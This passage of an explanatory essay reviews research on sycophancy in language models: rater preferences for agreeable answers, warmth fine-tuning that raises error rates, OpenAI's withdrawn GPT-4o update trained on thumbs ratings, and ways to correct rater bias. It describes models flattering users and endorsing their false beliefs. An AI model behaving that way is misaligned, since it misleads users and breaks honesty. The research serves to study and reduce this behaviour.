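In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression estimated a weight for each feature. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

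Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors that an answer would be preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. The estimated weights on matching the user's stated beliefs and matching their implied beliefs were too confounded to trust separately, so Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect. Errors in GPT-4's labels for truthfulness may also have distorted the weights.

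A second experiment bears more directly on perception. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and, for each one, paired a truthful answer that explained the user's mistake with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held these beliefs, so a wish to hear good news about themselves can't easily explain why they sometimes preferred the false answer. More likely, they couldn't tell which answer was right.

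Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. Agreement is pleasant but untrue only when the user is wrong. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

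| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Among the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple account that raters generally reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues may have partly measured a preference for answers that agreed with users who were right.

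The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is still large. Its voters are the users themselves, so they may enjoy the agreement, share the mistaken belief, or both. These gaps also don't control for other qualities, which the earlier regression tried to do.

Sycophancy has sources other than raters. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

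### Training for warmth without any raters

A chatbot can become less accurate as it becomes friendlier even without biased comparisons. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to imitate the rewrites.

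Before this training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise for plain questions was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract, and the effect depended on what else the user said.

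| User's message | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Question with an incorrect belief | 11.0 |

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Lost ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest fell by 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
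- **Shorter answers.** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself.** Three of the models, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.

Asking models to be warm in their instructions, with no training at all, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

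No rater chose between answers during the warmth training, so a bias in such choices can't be the direct cause. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, and that models learn the association. In that case, warmer text in the training data tends to be less accurate, and a developer with exactly the right exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness could still make a chatbot less truthful by training it for tone. Raters may also have already taught the original models to put harmony first, and warmth training brought this out. The researchers checked only a sample of 50 rewrites, so some rewrites may have weakened corrections, and the warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth.

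### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was trained partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose, for example, that the main reward has weights of (2, 1) on truthfulness and pleasantness, and the thumbs have weights of (0.5, 2) because users notice tone more easily than errors. Adding the two gives (2.5, 3). The exchange rate falls from 2 to 0.83, and a pleasant falsehood now scores higher than a blunt truth, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

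Testing didn't prevent the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, OpenAI had told testers to look at tone and style but gave no specific instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in live trials liked it. Users' short-term reactions had also helped to train the update, so a trial that relied on more of these reactions was likely to have the same faults.

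OpenAI's account fits the idea that people reward a pleasant tone, but it doesn't explain why they do. Users may have seen through the flattery and still enjoyed it, which would mean they really do place weight on pleasantness, or they may have believed it. OpenAI has also said that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, which resembles the warmth result more than a mistake by raters.

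### Inferring the weights from what people say

Psychologists have estimated similar weights from speech. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Yoon and colleagues published in 2020. Participants imagined that someone had baked a cake or written a poem and wanted a speaker's opinion. They saw the speaker's true opinion as a number of hearts, then picked one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". The instructions asked them to be informative, kind, or both.

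The model behind the analysis gives each remark a utility:

U = ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre

U_inf is the logarithm of the probability that a listener will work out the speaker's real opinion, and U_soc is how favourable an opinion the listener will infer on average. U_pre measures how well the remark shows that the speaker strikes a certain balance between informing and being kind, given by a number φ between 0 (all kindness) and 1 (all information). The probability of a remark is proportional to e^(αU), where α is an inverse temperature.

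This design avoids the perception problem because participants know the speaker's true opinion before they choose. It also separates the two goals, since calling a cake "amazing" is kind whether the cake is wonderful or terrible, but informative only if it is wonderful.

| Goal given to participants | Balance they projected (φ) | Weight on projecting it (ω_pre) |
|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.49 | 0.62 |
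| Be kind | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.54 |

People who wanted to be both informative and kind tended to describe bad work indirectly. Saying a cake is "not amazing", for example, gives the baker some information without calling the cake terrible. The weights on appearances are large, so a developer who scored only truthfulness and politeness would leave out a third thing people care about. But the experiment shows what people choose to say themselves. Raters choose what they would like a chatbot to say, and someone who tells white lies may still want an honest chatbot.

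Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios, with one to five stars instead of hearts. Models that reasoned before answering projected a balance that favoured informativeness more, with φ higher by 0.21 to 0.23. When told to make someone feel good, the models shifted much further than people did. Their answers implied a high weight on appearing kind but low weights on both information and actual kindness, a pattern that Murthy and colleagues had predicted for sycophancy.

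Murthy and colleagues also followed two smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through training on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, but the differences between Qwen and Llama persisted with either dataset, much as Christian and colleagues found for reward models. The training was short, and in half the runs the reward model had learned from parts of both datasets, which may have made the datasets look more alike than they are. The weights also describe choices among eight fixed remarks, and Murthy and colleagues ran into technical problems when they tried to extend the method to free text.

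### Value, attention and defaults

Tone is one of several things that can come between what raters value and what they choose. Xing writes the logarithm of the odds of choosing the first answer as

log-odds = η + β·Δ

Δ is the difference in value the rater would see after considering everything relevant. β is how much of that difference the rater notices, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the friendlier one. Both β and η can vary from pair to pair. If the blunt truth beats the polite falsehood 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.5, which different combinations of Δ, β and η could produce.

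| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are close in value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The truth is much better, but raters rarely notice | 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The truth is better, but raters lean towards the friendly answer | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| The falsehood is better, but raters lean towards the blunt answer | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Xing proves the general result that, for any values of the answers and any levels of attention, some set of defaults will reproduce the choices exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because with uneven attention, any set of values that agrees with the majority on each pair can still explain the choices.

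The colouring of truth by tone is a default of this kind, with η = k·w_t·Δp. A Bradley–Terry model can fit the resulting choices perfectly, so the colouring can't be detected from them. Uneven attention can sometimes be detected. Suppose three answers A, B and C have real values of 2, 1 and 0, and raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks B first, because raters easily notice only B's advantage over C.

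In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, Xing found that circular preferences made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds between pairs of chatbots, against 2.5% expected from noise. Pooling different people and prompts can also create circular preferences, so this doesn't show that attention was the cause.

### Helping raters to see the truth

If choices alone can't separate these explanations, developers need other evidence about how raters judge. *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, makes a broader case for studying human judgement. It argues that human judgements enter at every stage of training and oversight, yet researchers have hardly examined their cognitive and social properties. It calls for research on five bottlenecks: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited ability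 to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and claims that take expertise to verify. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal also by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, asks what human feedback signals measure.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from AISI, suggests pooling raters' judgements and weighting some raters more than others, as well as discussion, more time and help from AI. But pooling doesn't remove a bias towards tone that all the raters share. Giving confident raters more weight helps if people feel unsure when tone misleads them, but does harm if a confident-sounding answer makes them feel confident too.

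AI assistance has had mixed results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deception. One form of assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers with short reasons. In the other, an AI split the task into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high. The table compares raters' majority answers with and without help.

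| Measure | Three candidates: before → after | Split task: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Raters did better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. On one set of factual questions, the three candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, perhaps partly because that assistant couldn't search the web. These comparisons don't establish cause and effect, as Shi and colleagues caution, but they suggest that assistance can replace a bias towards tone with a bias towards the assistant's mistakes. Assistants may also favour tone, since the language models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers more often than people did.

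Experts can see more of the truth, which raises a. Hosking and colleagues recommend trained and well-motivated raters for this reason. But a doctor may want a different balance of candour and kindness than a patient does, so experts shouldn't make the overall choices for the people the chatbot will serve.

Hiding the tone while someone judges truth, for example by showing them only a neutral list of claims, keeps politeness out of the truthfulness scores. This corrects t but not the overall choices, which raters still make after reading the full answers. Even with perfect scores, the fitted weight on politeness is still w_p + k·w_t. Validity labels have the same limitation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose using such labels to rebalance the data, which would reduce confounding between agreement and truth but would not correct any misperception in the choices.

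We can subtract the bias if we measure it by asking raters only which answer is more truthful. Suppose they pick the true answer 95% of the time when the tone is the same, and the polite answer 68% of the time when both are true. The log-odds are 2.94 and 0.75, so k, the ratio of the second to the first, is about a quarter. If the fitted weights are 2 on truthfulness and 1.5 on politeness, the real weight on politeness is 1.5 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. This assumes that raters perceive truth in the same way when they make an overall choice. A direct question may make them check more carefully, which would make the estimate of k too small.

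**Checking facts before the choice** means raters don't need to judge truth by tone, provided they believe the checks. A developer could have someone verify the claims and show raters a note next to each answer, such as "the figure for the drug dose is wrong". The developer can test whether this works by showing the notes to a random half of the raters. On pairs of equally true answers, the polite one might win 82% of the time without notes and 73% with them, and the difference in log-odds, 0.5, would be k·w_t. The notes could also make truthfulness seem more important than usual, so the developer should check whether the weight on truthfulness rises by more than better perception would explain.

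Developers can also use verified labels directly in training. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude 2's reward model with an ideal one that always preferred truthful answers. They used each to select the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and about 25% with the ideal one. The ideal model's failures presumably occurred because some batches contained no truthful answer. A developer who enforces truthfulness this way can tolerate some bias in the raters, because an inflated weight on politeness doesn't change which of several equally true answers ranks first.

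Both notes and labels work only for claims that someone can verify. Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed separate categories for contested claims, religious and value-based claims, and personal experiences that no outsider can confirm. When a user asks whether they were right to leave a marriage, a fact-checker can add little, and raters will still judge the answer partly by how it sounds.
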